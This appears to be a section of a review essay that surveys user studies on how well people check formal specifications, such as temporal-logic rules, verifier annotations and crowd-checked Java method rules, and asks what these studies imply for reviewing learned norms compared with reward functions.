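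Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33 percent, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety review, wrongly accepting a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a dangerous specification through.

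Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, and the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The group is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on one confident expert to check the rules.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, gave 55 people a simpler choice, between "always wins" and "can lose". Average accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both experiments were harder than reading a single norm. The specifications in the second contained 43 to 97 symbols, and participants had to think about everything a specification allowed. People would probably do better with a rule as short as the cup rule, but with a list of 50 such rules they would again have to work out what the whole list allows.

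Researchers had seldom checked any of this. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) still call temporal logic "intuitive to humans" in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, though they acknowledge that user studies cast doubt on this. They respond that in practice experts write the specifications or programs derive them from data. This does not help with learned norms, because somebody has to check what the program derived.

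### Checking with a verifier

Programmers did much better when a tool could identify the wrong properties. In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), Nimmer and Ernst studied 41 experienced programmers who were new to ESC/Java, the verifier from their accuracy study. Each participant tried to annotate two of three small programs, with up to an hour for each. One of the three was the stack that Staats and colleagues later used. A program was complete when ESC/Java could prove that it would run without run-time errors.

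Some participants started with no help. Others had Houdini, a tool that silently adds any annotations from its own list that ESC/Java can verify. The rest started with Daikon's properties, inferred from a good, small or tiny set of tests. Nobody finished the hardest program, a queue. On the other two, 36 percent of participants succeeded without help and 71 percent with either tool.

With the tiny set of tests, only about half of Daikon's properties for the stack were correct, but Nimmer and Ernst found no sign that participants who started from such lists did worse than those with no help. Whatever participants started with, 98 percent of the final annotations were correct on the two easier programs and 88 percent on the queue. Every participant who started from properties inferred from the good tests finished the two easier programs. The study was too small to rule out differences between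 the tools.

The verifier is the most plausible explanation for the contrast with Staats and colleagues, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, since one study used experienced programmers and the other mostly inexperienced students. Participants could delete an annotation when ESC/Java failed to prove it, without first thinking of a counterexample. Nimmer (2002) also makes the result conditional on a verifier, writing in *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* that imprecise properties are no hindrance "with the help of a static checker". An office has no such checker. A program can check whether a rule fits the recorded visits, but that would not flag the refrigerator rule, which fits all of them.

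### Noticing what is missing

Even with the verifier, programmers were better at removing wrong annotations than at supplying missing ones. On the queue, 88 percent of what they wrote was correct, but they had written only 64 percent of what the proof needed, even though ESC/Java's warnings included hints about the gaps. Most capture-the-flag participants also failed to notice an omission, since a specification that allows a loss lacks some constraint that would have prevented it.

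Researchers can ask people about every candidate rule, including those the miner rejected, so that no one has to notice which rules are missing. Sun, Brown and colleagues did this in *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd* (2019) with CrowdSpec, a system that pays online workers to check rules about pairs of Java methods. The rules took six forms, such as "a is never followed by b" and "a always precedes b", which gave 1,998 candidates for three Java classes.

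The 198 workers, most of them with computer science degrees, saw worked examples and had to pass a short test before they began. For each candidate rule, they read the documentation, saw whether a miner called SpecForge had marked the rule true or false, and said whether they agreed. The final label was the majority vote of up to five workers. A rule counted as true if breaking it would cause an error or be impossible in Java.

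| Java class | Recall, miner alone | Recall with workers | Precision, miner alone | Precision with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashSet, first study | 46% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| HashSet, repeat | 46% | 73% | 100% | 89% |
| StringTokenizer | 40% | 54% | 52% | 68% |
| StackAr | 79% | 93% | 100% | 87% |

The workers found many rules that the miner had missed, though in three of the four studies they also accepted some false ones. The accuracy above 93 percent that Sun and colleagues report means little, because only 6 to 9 percent of the candidate rules were true. A worker who called them all false would have scored between 91 and 94 percent.

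Quality control made a large difference. In an earlier attempt, workers passed the same kind of test but nobody monitored their answers afterward, and accuracy was between 42 and 52 percent, with precision below 14 percent. In the later studies, the researchers caught contradictory answers and suspiciously fast clicking. Workers still made mistakes, and the researchers examined 582 of them. In 37 percent, the worker's explanation was too unclear to interpret. Another 22 percent came from misunderstanding the Java class, and 22 percent from misunderstanding the rule or what made it true, for example by reversing the order of the two methods. In most of the remaining 19 percent, the worker gave the right reason but chose the wrong answer.

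This method could work for norms if the list of candidates is short. But an office kitchen with ten types of event has 90 ordered pairs. With the six rule forms, that makes 540 questions, or 2,700 answers if five colleagues respond to each. Most of the questions would be absurd, and people might stop reading them carefully. The method also can't reveal a missing rule that fits none of the six forms, such as one that applies only when the water is running.

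### Translations, examples and discussion

Translating formulas into plain language did not clearly help participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. Siu and colleagues presented the same specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. Even in English, readers still have to imagine what a specification allows. CrowdSpec's workers also read English, but their rules were much simpler and came with training and documentation.

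English words can also mislead. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, one group of students used a notation that called the operator X ("at the next step") `after`. Some put it between two clauses, as in English, and the software accepted the result with a different meaning. Renaming the operator `next_state` seemed to help. Principles that language models write in ordinary English avoid this notation, but it is harder to predict how a model will apply them.

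Hurley and colleagues tested whether drawing examples helps people judge if a specification always wins. Two of their three groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification before answering that it always wins, or one losing route before answering that it can lose. For one of these groups, a program checked that each route satisfied the specification. Accuracy was 62 percent for people who drew nothing, 66 percent for those who drew unchecked routes and 67 percent for those who drew checked routes. The differences were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

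Without the checker, 34 percent of the routes participants drew broke the specification, so people also had trouble telling whether a particular route satisfied it, though some may not have tried. When a specification allowed a loss, participants who missed this were more likely than those who noticed to have drawn routes that satisfied the specification. They took these examples of it working as evidence that it always would. One participant used a better method and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught.

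A program could search for such cases and show them to the reviewer. For the cup rule, it might show a visit in which someone uses five cups and washes one, then ask whether that is acceptable. Hurley and colleagues suggest something similar but have not tested it. This kind of help is probably the most promising for norms, because people would only have to judge the damaging case. They would not have to think of it themselves, which participants in these experiments often failed to do.

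*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further by removing the need to read formulas. Its learner shows a person traces to label as acceptable or unacceptable, and discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. The person can also answer questions in ordinary language. If each label eliminated half of the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one. But a single wrong label makes the learner discard the correct formula. If people label 95 percent of traces correctly, the chance that all 20 labels are correct is only 36 percent. A study with human users has not yet been done.

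Discussion among reviewers may catch such slips. To establish the right answers for CrowdSpec, three of the researchers judged all the candidates separately and then discussed their disagreements. Most were oversights or misunderstandings about what counted as true. The experiment can't show how accurate the discussion was, because the discussion itself determined which answers counted as right. People would still disagree about some norms after everyone had understood the question, and a reviewer would want to know about those disagreements too.

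### The missing comparison with rewards

None of these experiments gave participants a reward function. Siu and colleagues compared three presentations of the same rules, and the other studies each used only one kind of rule. The results show that people often fail to check rules correctly, but the claimed advantage of rules depends on whether people would do better or worse with rewards, which these experiments didn't test.

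Rules probably have a clear advantage over a reward function stored in a neural network, which nobody can read. Their advantage over a short table of rewards is less certain. "Minus 10 for taking a colleague's bottle" is as easy to understand as a rule against taking it. Predicting what the agent will do is harder with the table, because the reader has to know whether anything in the kitchen is worth more than 10. However, the table also shows how the agent will trade one norm off against another, which a plain list of rules does not.

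A fair experiment would train both kinds of learner on the same behavior, then show one group of participants the rules, a second group the rewards, and a third only examples of the agent's behavior. Participants would predict what the agent does in new situations, pick out planted errors, and say what was missing. Malomgré and Simoens propose auditing reward models by testing cases instead of reading. If people find as many errors that way as by reading rules, readable rules would offer less of an advantage than their supporters expect.
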